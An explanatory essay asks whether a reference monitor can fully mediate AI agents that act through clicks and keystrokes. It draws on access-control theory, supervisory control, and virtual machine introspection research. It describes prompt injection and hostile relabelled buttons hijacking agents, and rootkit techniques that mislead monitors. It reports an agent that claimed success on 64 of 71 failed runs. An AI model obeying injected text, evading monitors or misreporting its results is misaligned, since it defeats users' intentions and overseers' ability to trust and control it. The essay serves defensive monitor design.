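# Is complete mediation possible for agents that act through screens and keystrokes?

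## Reference monitors and agents that use a screen

A reference monitor checks every access to a computer system's protected resources, such as files, devices or accounts, against a policy. By definition, it is tamperproof and small enough to verify. Complete mediation is one part of this ideal and means that no access bypasses the check. Both ideas date from the 1970s and concern ordinary programs, which explicitly request resources from the operating system.

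Computer-use agents are AI systems that operate software through its graphical interface, usually by reading screenshots and sending clicks and keystrokes. In *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, Sager, Meyer and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a smartphone agent to propose meeting dates by email, which the agent does through simulated touches. The agent could use the same kind of touches to delete the mailbox or write to the wrong person, so whoever deploys it has reason to want a checkpoint that works whatever the agent attempts. It is unclear whether such a checkpoint can give the guarantee of a reference monitor, because a touch or click carries so little information about what it will do.

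### The three requirements

In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, but no system on the market could reliably isolate these users from one another. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of a panel that assumed a malicious user with legitimate access who writes programs to defeat the controls. The panel proposed the reference monitor as a defence. It checks every reference by any program to any program, data or device against a list of authorised types of reference. The list can be pictured as a matrix with users and programs as rows, files and devices as columns, and the permitted operations, such as reading or writing, in each cell.

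The hardware and software that put this idea into practice have to meet three requirements:

- The mechanism must be tamper proof. An attacker who can alter it can remove any protection it gives.
- It must always be invoked. If some group of programs runs without the check, those programs become part of the security apparatus, and they too must be tamper proof and open to verification.
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and the analysis must be complete. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works correctly in all cases.

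Anderson described a real system that broke the requirements for a reference monitor. The Honeywell HIS 635 computer had a hardware register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory. For input and output, however, the program called on the operating system, GCOS III, most of which ran with that confinement suspended, so the check was not always invoked. If GCOS III is itself counted as the checking mechanism, then the mechanism had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many for anyone to analyse completely. Security engineers now call all the components that must behave correctly for a guarantee to hold the trusted computing base. The GCOS case shows how a gap in the checking enlarges this base, because the code that runs unchecked must also behave correctly.

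Three years later, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed complete mediation, the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority," among eight design principles. Saltzer and Schroeder applied the rule to initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal running. They were suspicious of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. They also required a foolproof way of identifying the source of every request, which is difficult when AI agents are involved. They offered the principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one needs careful review but may still be acceptable.

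### One file deletion

The scheme works well for system calls, which are the requests a program makes to the kernel, the core of the operating system. *Access Control Fundamentals*, a textbook chapter, breaks such requests down into a subject (a user or process), an operation and an object. For example, a program can delete a file on Linux with the unlink call, documented in the Linux man-pages under *unlink(2)*. The name of the call gives the operation, its single argument is the path of the object, and the kernel already has a record of the calling process, which is the subject.

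When a process asks to delete a file, the kernel looks up the path and runs a security hook before it removes anything. A security hook is a point in the kernel's code where an added security module can refuse the request. According to *Linux Security Module Development* in the Linux kernel documentation, the hook for deletions receives the parent directory and the file, and returns zero if it grants permission. A process without write access to the directory gets an error, and the file is not deleted.

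Even in the kernel, the meaning of a request depends on context. The path "notes.txt" refers to different files depending on the calling process's working directory. But the kernel keeps track of that directory and resolves the path itself, so the check applies to the actual file. The check has to run at a point where the kernel knows the target. Linux programs can exchange data through a kind of communication endpoint, or socket, whose name lies outside the file system and so isn't covered by ordinary file permissions. According to the Linux kernel documentation, the general socket hooks could not control these connections adequately because they run before the kernel looks up the target socket. The developers added two more hooks deeper in the code, where the target is known.

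### How a computer-use agent acts

A computer-use agent consists of a model and a harness, the software around the model that takes screenshots and delivers its clicks and keystrokes. The documentation page *Computer use tool* from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes the loop in which they work:

1. The harness sends the model the user's task and a picture of the screen.
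2. The model replies with an action, for instance a left click at the pixel coordinates (512, 742) or a press of the Return key.
3. The harness translates that reply into a real input on the machine, normally a virtual one set aside for the agent.
4. The harness takes a new screenshot and returns it to the model, which picks the next action or ends the task with a text answer.

Each click at given coordinates and each key press is an input event. Anthropic's toolset has 17 tools, including ones for several kinds of click, dragging, scrolling and typing. The typing tool takes only a string of text, which goes to "the current keyboard focus", meaning whichever field is active.

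Harnesses do not always give the model a new screenshot between events. Claude can return a click, text to type and a screenshot request in one reply, and the harness carries them out in order. Because one batch can complete a multi-step action, Anthropic advises developers who want a human to confirm consequential actions to request confirmation before each event. The open agent system in *NorthCUA Technical Report* (2026) also runs several actions from a single reply. Its desktop software manages the foreground window and input focus so that each action reaches the intended control.

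OpenAI supports an interface of single mouse and keyboard actions, such as a click at (405, 157) followed by typing "penguin". In its developer guide, however, it goes further and recommends that its model GPT-6 Astra write a short program to operate the interface, possibly with loops and conditions. The harness then receives code, and the input events are created only as the code runs. A developer who wants to check the events one at a time has to place the check below the program, in the library or operating system that delivers them.

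### Intercepting inputs and checking accesses

Many AI agents act by calling functions that a developer has defined, such as `send_email(to, subject, body)`, rather than by using a screen. A monitor on that function can identify the operation from the function's name and the recipient from its first argument. It can then enforce a rule against emailing addresses outside the company with a string comparison.

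An agent that sends the same message through a mail program types an address and some text, then issues `click(450, 320)`. The click may land on the Send button, on Discard or on an empty margin, depending on the interface state, meaning the windows, focus, layout, open dialogs and application data that together determine what an input event will do. The policy concerns an effect, here the disclosure of a message to an outsider, but the click request contains only two coordinates, which don't identify the message or the outsider.

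Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Computer-Use Agents*, describe a click as "low-level and weakly semantic" but still high-risk when it confirms a destructive operation. They also point out that the action a model selects differs from the permission the system finally exercises. In the mail example, the model selects a position on the screen, and the mail program exercises the permission through the account the user is already logged into.

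A harness can intercept every input event without being able to check every access to a protected resource. In the loop above, Anthropic's model has no direct connection to the machine, so every click it requests passes through the developer's code, where the developer can log, delay or refuse it. But checking an access requires knowing which access, if any, an input event will cause. A harness might examine two hundred clicks and keystrokes, apply a rule to each, and never apply the rule about outside email, because nothing it examined was marked as an email.

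An agent can also cause an effect without a click that looks important. OpenAI tells developers to treat typing sensitive information into a form as transmitting it, even if no one presses a submit button, so a monitor that checks only when the button is pressed would act too late.

A check in the harness can run on every input, but Anderson requires a check on every reference to programs, data and devices. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty to a semantic gap, a term used earlier in research on virtual machines for the gap between the low-level events a monitor can observe and the high-level terms in which people write its policy. Ordinary computers reduce the problem with layers. The kernel controls which files a browser may write, and the browser, which can distinguish between websites, controls which cookies go to which site. According to the paper,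 agents turn a broad instruction into low-level actions without comparable layers in between.

That description is fair for the path from the user's instruction to the click, but it fits the path after the click less well. After the click, the input still passes through an application, a kernel and often a network before it reaches the sink, the component where the action takes effect, such as a mail server or a file system. The recipient's address exists as explicit data somewhere along that path, but a check at the harness happens before that point.

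### Labels, hostile text and borrowed authority

A monitor at the harness could try to identify what is under the pointer. On a web page it can consult the DOM (document object model), the browser's tree of the page's buttons, fields and text. Desktop applications offer an accessibility tree, a similar description of the controls in a window, intended mainly for screen readers and other assistive software. Chen and colleagues note that such structures can provide a precise way to find and operate controls, and web agents in the *NorthCUA Technical Report* receive DOM information alongside their screenshots. But the page or application itself supplies the description, so a hostile page can label a payment button "Cancel", and a monitor that relies on the label will allow the click.

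Attackers can also target the agent directly through prompt injection, placing text or images where the agent will read them in order to make it act against its user's wishes. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes follows commands in web pages or images even when they conflict with the user's instructions. The company runs classifiers on screenshots, and when they flag a likely injection, they steer the model to check whether the instruction came from the user. Anthropic still advises keeping the agent away from sensitive data. OpenAI's rule for developers is that text on a screen cannot grant permission.

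An agent hijacked by prompt injection is a case of what Norm Hardy called the confused deputy in 1988. His example was a compiler that had permission to write to a system directory, where it kept usage statistics. A user asked it to write debugging output to a file in that directory that held the billing records, and the compiler overwrote them. The user had no right to touch that file, but the compiler did, so the access check passed. An agent working inside someone's logged-in accounts is in the same position whenever a web page supplies the instruction. Checking every access does little to help if the check considers only whose account is in use. Saltzer and Schroeder's requirement for a reliable way to identify the source of every request is hard to meet because a click prompted by the user and a click prompted by a web page arrive as the same input event.

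### How capable the agents are

Agents that use a screen now complete most of the tasks in OSWorld, the standard desktop test, which gives them jobs in real applications and checks the results with a script. *CURA* (Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on qwen3.7-plus on 361 of the tasks and reports a mean score of 82.9, against a human reference of 72.4. Its comparison table lists Claude Opus 5 at 83.4 and Claude Fable 5 at 86.0. *Qwen-CUA* (2026) reports 86.2 on a 360-task version. Its agent had only screenshots, with no DOM, accessibility tree or command line, and averaged 18.8 actions per task. The Claude figures are for older models, as Anthropic announced a successor on November 9 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

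The scores are less precise than their decimals suggest. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) divided more than 300 tasks into over 2,800 subgoals and judged progress through each task. Claude Opus 5's score fell to 75.7% on that measure. Benchmarks can also score agents too low. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) audited 150 runs that five benchmarks had marked as failures and found 15.3% of the verdicts wrong, mostly because of false negatives from the automatic evaluator.

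How the agent reported its failures matters more for oversight. In the experiment by Kumar and colleagues, 71 of the 361 runs fell short of a full solution, and the agent claimed success at the end of 64 of those (90%). It could explicitly declare failure but never did so in roughly 9,100 calls. Its working notes often recorded the difficulty ("I've been going in circles") before it declared the job done. Kumar and colleagues found no evidence of strategic deception, but a monitor that relied on the agent's own account would have missed those 64 failures.

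CURA, the monitor they built in response, watches the run from outside. At every step it combines six signals, such as phrases of frustration in the agent's reasoning, the number of tokens it produces and how far the new screen departs from what successful runs would lead one to expect. The combined score S<sub>t</sub> feeds a running total:

W<sub>t</sub> = max(0, W<sub>t−1</sub> + S<sub>t</sub> − 0.5)

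The total starts at zero, rises while the signals look bad and falls while they look normal. CURA raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold. Kumar and colleagues set the threshold using held-out successful runs so that, with 95% confidence, no more than a chosen share of successful runs will set off the alarm. With that share at 10%, CURA caught 42.3% of the failures, typically 31 steps before the end of the run.

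CURA estimates whether a task is going badly, which is useful for deciding when to call in a stronger model or a person. Unlike a reference monitor, it does not check whether a particular access is allowed, so an agent that competently emails the wrong person may not trigger it. The certificate limits false alarms but not missed failures, and at this setting CURA missed more than half of all failures. The experiment did not include an agent trying to evade the alarm.

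## Why a click or a keystroke has no fixed meaning

The request `click(450, 320)` passes through several layers of software before it changes a message or a file. Each layer routes the event according to its own stored state. A key press carries even less information than a click, since it has no position.

### From the mouse to the mail server

Suppose that a person at an ordinary desktop presses the left mouse button over the Send button of a mail program.

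1. The mouse reports the press and the distance it has moved, but not where the pointer is. The operating system's driver turns these reports into device events.
2. The window system, which manages the screen for all programs, works out the pointer's position from the movements. The result depends on the acceleration setting, the resolution and the arrangement of monitors. A harness usually skips the mouse and supplies coordinates directly, but if it has shrunk the screenshot to half size, it has to double them again.
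3. The window system sends the event to the topmost window at that position. A notification that has just slid over the mail program receives the click instead, and an open menu often captures every click until it closes.
4. The program searches its layout for the control under the pointer, a step known as hit testing. The answer depends on the window's size, the scroll position and anything that lies on top. A web page can lay an invisible element over a visible button.
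5. The program runs the event handler, the code that responds to clicks on that control. A web page can swap this code at any time without altering how the button looks.
6. The handler reads the application's data, such as which message is open, who its recipients are and which account the user has logged into.
7. The program sends a request to the mail server, and the server delivers the message. The effect occurs only here.

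A difference at any of these steps can change the outcome. In a file manager, a click on Delete removes whichever files are selected, and they may have been selected several clicks earlier. Windows dialogs usually put OK to the left of Cancel, while macOS dialogs put OK on the right, so a click at the same place in two similar dialogs can confirm an operation on one system and cancel it on the other.

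### From the keyboard to the focused control

A keyboard sends a code for a physical key, and the active layout turns that code into a character. The key to the right of Tab produces Q on a US layout and A on a French one. Shift, Ctrl and Caps Lock change the result. With input software for Chinese or Japanese, Enter may accept a suggested word instead of submitting a form.

The window system handles some key combinations itself, such as Alt+Tab, and sends other keystrokes to the window that has keyboard focus. Within that window, the program passes the keystroke to the focused control, even if the pointer is somewhere else.

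A dialog for deleting a folder might have a text field, which has the focus, and two buttons, Cancel and Delete. Pressing Tab, Tab, Enter deletes the folder if the focus moves from the field to Cancel and then to Delete, but leaves the folder alone if the focus moves to Delete first and then to Cancel. The two versions of the dialog can look identical when they open, because the focus order need not follow the visual order, and a web page can set it with an HTML attribute. On macOS, a system setting determines whether Tab stops at buttons. A highlight normally shows where the focus is, but a harness that sends all three keys in one batch takes no screenshot between them, so the agent can't see where the focus has moved before Enter is pressed.

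A shortcut's effect also depends on the program. Ctrl+Enter sends the message in Gmail and inserts a page break in Microsoft Word. Ctrl+W closes a tab in most browsers, but at a Linux command line it usually erases the previous word. Ctrl+V inserts whatever is on the clipboard, so a monitor must also track earlier copying to determine what a paste will disclose.

### Inputs without a moment of commitment

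Many programs have no single input that commits the user, as a click on Send does, so it isn't enough to check only that kind of input and let most others through. An online editor like Google Docs saves changes as the user types, and anyone else with the document open can read them almost immediately. A search box with live suggestions sends a partial query to a server after each keystroke or short pause. If an agent pastes a password into that box by mistake, the password leaves the machine before anyone presses Enter. This is the practical reason for OpenAI's rule that typing into a form counts as transmission.

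An action can also take effect later than the click that appears to trigger it. Gmail holds a sent message for 5 to 30 seconds so the user can cancel it. A monitor that ties its policy to particular inputs must therefore account for which input causes the effect, and when, in each application under its current settings.

### Two dialogs that look the same

The difficulty can be stated exactly. Let s be the interface state, O(s) the information about it that reaches the monitor, a the input the agent requests, and E(s, a) the effect of that input in that state. The monitor applies a rule D(O(s), a), which returns either "allow" or "block". Now suppose there are two possible states, s<sub>1</sub> and s<sub>2</sub>, such that

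O(s<sub>1</sub>) = O(s<sub>2</sub>), E(s<sub>1</sub>, a) is permitted, and E(s<sub>2</sub>, a) is forbidden.

The rule has the same arguments in both states, so it returns the same answer. Returning "allow" lets the forbidden effect through in s<sub>2</sub>, while returning "block" prevents a permitted effect in s<sub>1</sub>. A more intelligent monitor does no better with the same information.

Suppose the rule forbids emailing anyone outside the company, and the mail program shows a dialog reading "Send to Anna Berg?" with a Send button at (640, 420). Anna Berg's address book entry contains a company address in s<sub>1</sub> and an outside address in s<sub>2</sub>. The dialog displays only her name, so the two screenshots are identical. A monitor that receives only the screenshot and `click(640, 420)` must either allow the click and risk sending mail to an outsider, or block it and risk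 stopping mail to a colleague.

If the monitor decides at random, allowing the click with probability p, it lets the forbidden message through with probability p in s<sub>2</sub> and blocks the legitimate one with probability 1 − p in s<sub>1</sub>. The two error rates always add up to 1, so randomizing can lower one only by raising the other. *Supervisory Control of Probabilistic Discrete Event Systems under Partial Observation* (2018) applies the same principle, that states a controller cannot tell apart should require the same control action, to controllers that act probabilistically.

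Memory can help, because O(s) may include everything the monitor has recorded so far. A monitor that recorded the address when someone created the entry can tell the two dialogs apart, as long as nobody has edited the entry since.

A monitor can still be safe if it blocks more inputs, allowing one only if its effect would be permitted in every possible state that matches what the monitor observes. For a single decision, no safe rule based on the same observations allows more, since any such rule has to block an input whose effect would be forbidden in some matching state. The more the interface hides, the more acceptable inputs the rule may block. If the mail program shows contacts' names but never their addresses, the rule blocks all mail to those contacts, including colleagues. The monitor's designers also need to know which states are possible and what the input would do in each.

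Allowing exactly the permitted effects requires removing one of the premises of the argument, which can be done in four ways:

- The monitor can obtain more of the state, for instance by reading the address from the mail program's data. It does not need the whole state, only enough to separate the cases in which the policy gives different answers. The source has to be trustworthy, though, and a label supplied by a hostile page is not.
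- The system can hold the state still. If the monitor has verified the address book and nobody can edit it afterwards, s<sub>2</sub> cannot arise. Without such a hold, even a correct reading can go out of date while the agent decides where to click.
- The harness can restrict the inputs. It might refuse clicks in the mail program and offer the agent a function that takes the full address as an argument. But if it blocks only the click on Send and forgets Ctrl+Enter, the problem remains.
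- A checkpoint can examine the effect itself. The mail server receives the actual address with the outgoing message and can reject it, whatever the dialog displayed.

### What a monitor can enforce in theory

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider studied mechanisms that work by observing a program's steps and terminating the program when it is about to violate a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls are examples. He proved that such mechanisms can enforce only safety properties. A policy is a safety property if each run of the program can be judged on its own, and if every run that breaks the policy does so at some finite point, after which no continuation can repair the violation.

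The rule against outside email passes this test because a run breaks it the moment a message goes out. A promise that every paying customer will eventually receive a service fails it, since a late service might still arrive. A ban on information flow fails for a different reason, because deciding whether one value reveals another requires comparing runs.

Schneider's theorem says that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, but it cannot enforce all of them. For example, it cannot enforce a rule that nobody may be denied a resource for more than a set number of seconds, because it cannot stop time from passing. Schneider also noted that a mechanism enforcing a stricter policy enforces the original one too, but may prohibit acceptable runs or, in the extreme case, all runs.

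The theorem also assumes that the monitor receives the right events. In one of Schneider's examples, the policy is that a program may not send a message after reading a file. A two-state automaton enforces this policy by moving to its second state when the program reads a file and rejecting any later Send. This works only if every way of sending a message registers as a Send, and Schneider named complete mediation as one way to ensure that the monitor's input is correct and complete. A stream of clicks contains no event called Send, so a monitor in the harness does not meet this assumption, and the theorem does not apply to it.

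Basin, Jugé and colleagues, in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012), dealt with the problem of the clock by dividing actions into two groups. A monitor can prevent controllable actions. It can detect "only observable" actions, such as a tick of the clock, but cannot stop them. They also required the monitor to prevent every run that violates the policy (soundness) and to leave every compliant run alone (transparency). Their theorem gives conditions that are both necessary and sufficient. Provided that a computer can decide which finite sequences of actions are possible in the system, a policy is enforceable exactly when:

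1. every possible run that violates the policy has a finite beginning that does not end in an only observable action and that no continuation can make compliant
2. a computer can decide whether a given finite sequence is the beginning of a possible, compliant run
3. the empty sequence, in which nothing has happened yet, is compliant.

Basin and colleagues illustrated the theorem with two timing rules. A monitor can enforce a ban on logging in for three time units after a failure, because it can block the login. It cannot enforce a rule that a delivery must follow each request within three time units. If no delivery has occurred by the third tick, the run is still compliant, but the monitor cannot prevent the fourth tick, which would break the rule.

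Autosave raises the same problem. Suppose a harness can refuse keystrokes but cannot stop an editor from saving, and the policy forbids saving a secret to the server. After the agent types the secret, the run is still compliant, because the agent might delete the text before the next save. If the editor saves first, that save completes the violation, and the harness cannot prevent it. By the theorem, the harness therefore cannot enforce this policy exactly. It can enforce a stricter policy that forbids typing the secret at all, but this also blocks typing that would have done no harm.

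### Histories that look alike

In Basin and colleagues' model, the monitor receives every action, including those it cannot prevent. The dialog example has the opposite limitation, because the monitor could refuse the click but lacks a fact about the state. Control engineers studied this case in the 1980s, in work on supervisors for factories and railways. Such a supervisor watches a sequence of events and switches some of the possible next events on or off. The central result comes from Lin and Wonham's *On observability of discrete-event systems* (1988). Ramadge and Wonham restated it for a general audience of engineers in *The Control of Discrete Event Systems* (1989).

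Let L be the set of all histories that the system can produce, and K the set of histories the designer wants to allow. K is not empty, and it contains every beginning of each history in it. The theorem is that a supervisor relying only on the events it observes can make the system produce exactly K if and only if K is controllable and observable. *Conditions for Hierarchical Supervisory Control under Partial Observation* (2019) gives compact definitions of both terms, which amount to the following for such a K:

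- K is controllable if an event that the supervisor cannot switch off never leads from a history in K to one outside it.
- K is observable if, for any two histories h and h′ in K that look the same to the supervisor and any event e that it can switch off, the following holds: when he is in K and h′e is possible, h′e is also in K. Here he means the history h followed by the event e.

Here "observable" describes the set of allowed histories, whereas Basin and colleagues used it for an action that a monitor can detect but not prevent. In the mail example, h is a history that ends with the dialog for the colleague, h′ is one that ends with the identical dialog for the outsider, and e is the click on Send. The click is allowed after h but possible and forbidden after h′, so K is not observable and no exact supervisor exists. Unlike the one-step argument, the theorem also shows that an exact supervisor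 exists if there is no such pair of histories and the uncontrollable events are harmless.

It also complicates falling back on the most permissive safe rule. A single click always has such a rule, but Ramadge and Wonham point out that whole histories may not. In a variation on the mail example, suppose that importing a contacts file gives Anna Berg an outside address, and that the supervisor cannot observe an import but can disable the import feature. It can disable imports and allow Send, or allow imports and block Send. Both designs are safe, and each allows something the other prevents, but allowing everything that either design allows would let the forbidden message through. The theory provides no basis for choosing between them, so somebody has to decide whether the company needs imports more than it needs email.

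Ramadge and Wonham's remedy is a stricter condition, normality, under which the supervisor can tell from its observations alone whether a history is in the allowed set. A unique largest solution then always exists. But the supervisor may no longer switch off an event that it cannot observe, as Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2013) explain in *Relative Observability of Discrete-Event Systems and its Supremal Sublanguages*. In the mail example, this rules out disabling imports and leaves only the design that blocks Send. Cai and colleagues proposed an intermediate condition that also guarantees a unique largest solution and is generally less restrictive than normality.

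A railway example from Ramadge and Wonham shows how much safe behaviour a controller may have to rule out when it cannot observe every event. Two vehicles travel along a one-way track with four sections and must never occupy the same section, but the detectors miss some of their movements. The ideal behaviour, which excludes only the collisions, has 30 states and 40 transitions. The largest solution that satisfies normality and controllability has 26 states and 32 transitions. When one vehicle sets off, the other has to wait at the station until the first enters the fourth section, even though it could often leave safely while the first was in the second or third.

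A monitor might also intervene actively, for instance by pressing Escape to close a suspicious dialog. *Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) analyses supervisors that can only force events, pre-empting others. An exact supervisor of this kind exists only if, whenever several histories look the same to it, one forcing decision suits them all. There is generally no unique most permissive supervisor in this setting either.

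### Predicting a program and checking what it does

A monitor that knew the complete interface state and the program's code would still have to work out E(s, a). Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. A button's handler could run some program Q and, if Q halts, email an outsider. An algorithm that could predict, for every Q, whether a click leads to that email would also decide whether Q halts, so no such algorithm exists.

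The proof applies to arbitrary programs with unlimited memory. Real computers have finite memory, so an exhaustive search would settle the question in principle, but ordinary software has too many possible states to search. Many real handlers are short enough to analyse, and running a copy of the program often reveals the effect within seconds. But if the copy has done nothing after a minute, the monitor cannot in general rule out a later effect.

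A check at the moment of effect does not need the prediction. If Q halts, the handler tries to send its email, and the checkpoint compares the address with the policy. If Q runs forever, there is no email to check. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) gives the example of a policy that a program must never write to the boot sector, the part of a disk from which a computer starts. Whether an arbitrary program will ever do so is undecidable, but checking a finite run for such a write only requires going through its events. To prevent the write, a monitor has to look one step ahead and intercept it, which the kernel can do because the program has to request disk access from it.

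Hamlen and colleagues also distinguish two reasons why enforcement fails. A mechanism may lack the computing power to draw the right conclusion from the information it has, in which case a different mechanism might succeed. Or it may be unable to observe the events that matter to the policy, in which case every mechanism limited to the same observations also fails. A monitor that receives only screenshots and clicks can have both problems. For a rule about email recipients, moving the check to the mail server removes both, because the server receives the address and doesn't need to predict anything.

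The server also cannot always enforce a rule about who prompted a message, because a request the user wanted and one prompted by a hostile web page can be identical.

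## The semantic gap in virtual machine introspection

A monitor that receives too little of the interface state could read more of it from the application's own data. Since the early 2000s, security researchers have tried something similar on a larger scale, reading the state of an entire operating system from outside. That work is the source of the term "semantic gap" and shows what can go wrong when the monitored software is hostile.

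### Moving the monitor out of the operating system

Ordinary security software runs on the operating system it protects, so an intruder who takes over the kernel can switch it off or feed it false information. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own operating system, called the guest. It runs on top of a hypervisor, a smaller layer of software that shares out the real processor, memory and devices. In 2001, two computer scientists at the University of Michigan proposed moving everyday operating systems into virtual machines and running services such as logging and intrusion detection underneath, out of an intruder's reach.

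The drawback, which they called the semantic gap, is that a hypervisor handles memory pages, registers and disk blocks, while many of these services need to work with files, users and processes (running programs). To check whether a file has been altered, a service needs to know how the guest lays out files on its disk. Some services avoid the problem. A log that allows an exact replay of the machine needs only a starting checkpoint and a record of unpredictable events, such as incoming network packets. But using the log to find out which file an intruder changed still requires bridging the gap, and the two researchers conceded that this might be impossible if the intruder had modified the operating system.

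Garfinkel and Rosenblum's *A Virtual Machine Introspection Based Architecture for Intrusion Detection* (2003) gave the name virtual machine introspection to the practice of inspecting a guest from outside. Their prototype, Livewire, used a hypervisor to keep intruders away from the monitor, read the guest's memory and registers, and intercept some of its operations. They cited hypervisors of around 30,000 lines of code, which they considered simple enough to implement correctly, and wrote that a hypervisor can "completely mediate interactions between the host software and the underlying hardware". In theory, this design comes close to Anderson's reference monitor.

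But the guarantee covers only hardware. One part of Livewire stopped the guest's network card from entering promiscuous mode, in which it picks up traffic meant for other machines. This works even if an intruder controls the guest's kernel, because the policy is about the card and the guest can reach the card only through the hypervisor. The hypervisor can't enforce a policy about processes in the same way, because the hardware doesn't represent processes with names and owners. It is then much like a harness that intercepts every click but can't identify which one sends an email.

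### Listing processes from raw memory

Jain, Baig and colleagues (2014), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, use the task of listing a guest's running processes to show what the monitor has to reconstruct. On Linux, it can proceed as follows:

1. The monitor reads the processor register that holds the location of the guest's page tables. These tables translate the addresses used by the guest's kernel into locations in memory.
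2. It looks up the address of the first process descriptor. Linux keeps one of these records for each process and links them in a list.
3. It reads the fields it needs at fixed distances from the start of the record. If the process ID is 1,200 bytes in, for instance, the monitor interprets the bytes at that position as a number.
4. It follows a pointer to the next record and repeats the procedure until it returns to the first.

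A process descriptor has more than 50 fields, many of them pointers to other structures. According to Jain and colleagues, one running Linux kernel had a core set of 29,488 data structures of 231 types, so a policy about open files or network connections needs further reconstruction of the same kind.

Nothing in the bytes at position 1,200 identifies them as a process ID. The monitor relies on the assumptions that it has the right layout, that the kernel uses each field in the expected way, and that every process is in the list.

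### Where the interpretation comes from

The earliest tools relied on signatures written by hand. An expert studies the kernel and records the layout of its structures and rules for recognising them, for example that a certain pointer is never null. A new version of Linux appears every two or three months and may change the layout, so the expert must keep checking and updating the signatures. The method also assumes that the guest is not actively malicious.

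Other tools derive the layouts from the kernel's source code. They work out which structures can point to which others, then follow the pointers through memory from known starting points. These tools can make errors even when the kernel is uncompromised, because it leaves some outdated pointers that it will never follow again. To reduce such errors, several tools infer an object's type from its location, since kernels usually set aside a separate pool of memory for each type. A rootkit, malicious software that hides inside an operating system, can break this rule by taking memory from a different pool.

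A monitor can also learn signatures by observing a clean copy of the guest. In one version, the tool changes a field and checks whether the kernel crashes. If it does, an attacker cannot safely change the field that way either, so the field is a reliable way to recognise the structure. The method assumes that the guest will behave later as it did during training. *Bridging the Semantic Gap in Virtual Machine Introspection and Forensic Memory Analysis* (2025) extends this work by applying machine learning, first to memory from the remote login program OpenSSH and then to whole virtual machines.

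The hypervisor can place a small reporting program in the guest instead of interpreting memory from outside. One system hides the program inside a randomly chosen process so malware cannot predict where it is. The hypervisor can protect the program from tampering, but the program still depends on the guest's kernel to run it and give it accurate information about other processes.

The monitoring tools can also run on a second, trusted machine. Fu and Lin (2012), in *Space Traveling across VM*, ran ordinary Linux utilities such as ps, which lists processes, on a clean virtual machine and redirected some of its kernel's reads to the memory of the monitored guest. They had to choose those reads carefully because redirecting the kernel's stack, for example, would crash the clean machine, whose own code needs the return addresses stored there. They tested 15 utilities with 20 Linux kernels and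 measured an average overhead of 9.3 times. Nobody had to write a new tool or study the kernel's internals, but the method requires a trusted copy of the guest's operating system. It also interprets the guest's memory using the clean copy's layout, which a compromised guest may not follow.

### How a hostile guest misleads the monitor

Linux uses one list of processes for reporting and a separate structure for deciding which process runs next. A rootkit can therefore remove a process from the reporting list without stopping it. Srivastava, Singh and Giffin, in *Secure Observation of Kernel Behavior*, did this in a guest they were monitoring with XenAccess, an open-source introspection library. The process kept running, but the monitor's list omitted it. They also evaded monitoring of the guest's virtual disk by creating a second disk, stored in the guest's memory, that XenAccess did not cover.

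A monitor can respond by comparing sources. Livewire had a "lie detector" that compared the process list in the kernel's memory with the output of ps inside the guest, and it was effective against rootkits that falsified that output. But if a rootkit removes a process from the kernel's list, both sources omit the process and the comparison doesn't reveal it.

The monitor can get more independent evidence from the processor, which must load an ordinary process's page tables to run it. The monitor can therefore look for page tables in use that match no process in the list. A rootkit can avoid this check too, for example by running as an extra thread inside a legitimate process, so that the list is accurate but doesn't reveal the malicious code.

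*DKSM* (Bahram, Jiang and colleagues, 2010) describes an attack that changes what the fields in kernel data structures mean. Suppose a record contains a process ID and a user ID, both whole numbers. A compromised kernel can swap their positions. The guest still works because the altered kernel code follows the new arrangement, but an external monitor mistakes each number for the other. The kernel can also move the real data elsewhere and leave plausible decoys in the original fields. Programs inside the guest, the external monitor and the compromised kernel may then all have different information about the system. The prototype gave introspection tools false information about processes, kernel modules and network connections.

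To carry out this attack, an intruder has to change which code the kernel runs. The hypervisor can make the kernel's code read-only, but a rootkit may instead change a function pointer, a piece of data that determines which code runs next. Defences exist for these pointers too, but Jain and colleagues observe that introspection tools largely leave this attack out of consideration by assuming that the kernel started out benign and behaves as it did in training.

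### The weak gap and the strong gap

Jain and colleagues concluded that researchers were using "semantic gap" for two different problems. The weak semantic gap is the engineering problem of building tools that turn raw memory into a description of processes and files, which they considered largely solved. The strong semantic gap is the security problem of getting reliable information from a guest that may be hostile. It was still open in 2014 because existing solutions all relied on the often unstated assumption that the guest was benign.

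This assumption undermines the reason for moving the monitor out of the guest. Xen, a widely used hypervisor, had about 0.5 million lines of code, compared with 12 million for the Linux kernel. Between January 2006 and March 2014, researchers and vendors reported 24 vulnerabilities in Xen and 903 in Linux. Even a small, well-protected monitor depends on Linux if its policy works only when Linux maintains its process list correctly. Linux is then back in the trusted computing base, much as most of GCOS III was in Anderson's example.

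### Synchronous and periodic checks

A synchronous check interrupts an operation and finishes before the operation takes effect, so it can prevent a violation. A periodic check examines memory at intervals and usually finds a violation after it has happened. All the preventive systems that Jain and colleagues surveyed were synchronous and relied on memory protection, which lets a hypervisor transfer control to the monitor whenever something tries to write to a protected page.

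Livewire used this method for the kernel's code and its table of system calls, and blocked all the kernel backdoors in its tests. The protection caused no measurable slowdown in normal use because the guest has no legitimate reason to write to those areas. But stopping the guest at every write to ordinary data would be far too slow. Memory protection also applies to whole pages, so a pointer that should never change may share a page with a file size that changes constantly.

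Periodic checks add less overhead. One system in the survey scanned memory for 50 milliseconds every 5 seconds, with an overhead of about 1%. But malware that makes a change and reverses it between two scans can escape detection. Scans also disturb the timing of memory accesses, which may help a rootkit predict the next scan and remove the evidence beforehand.

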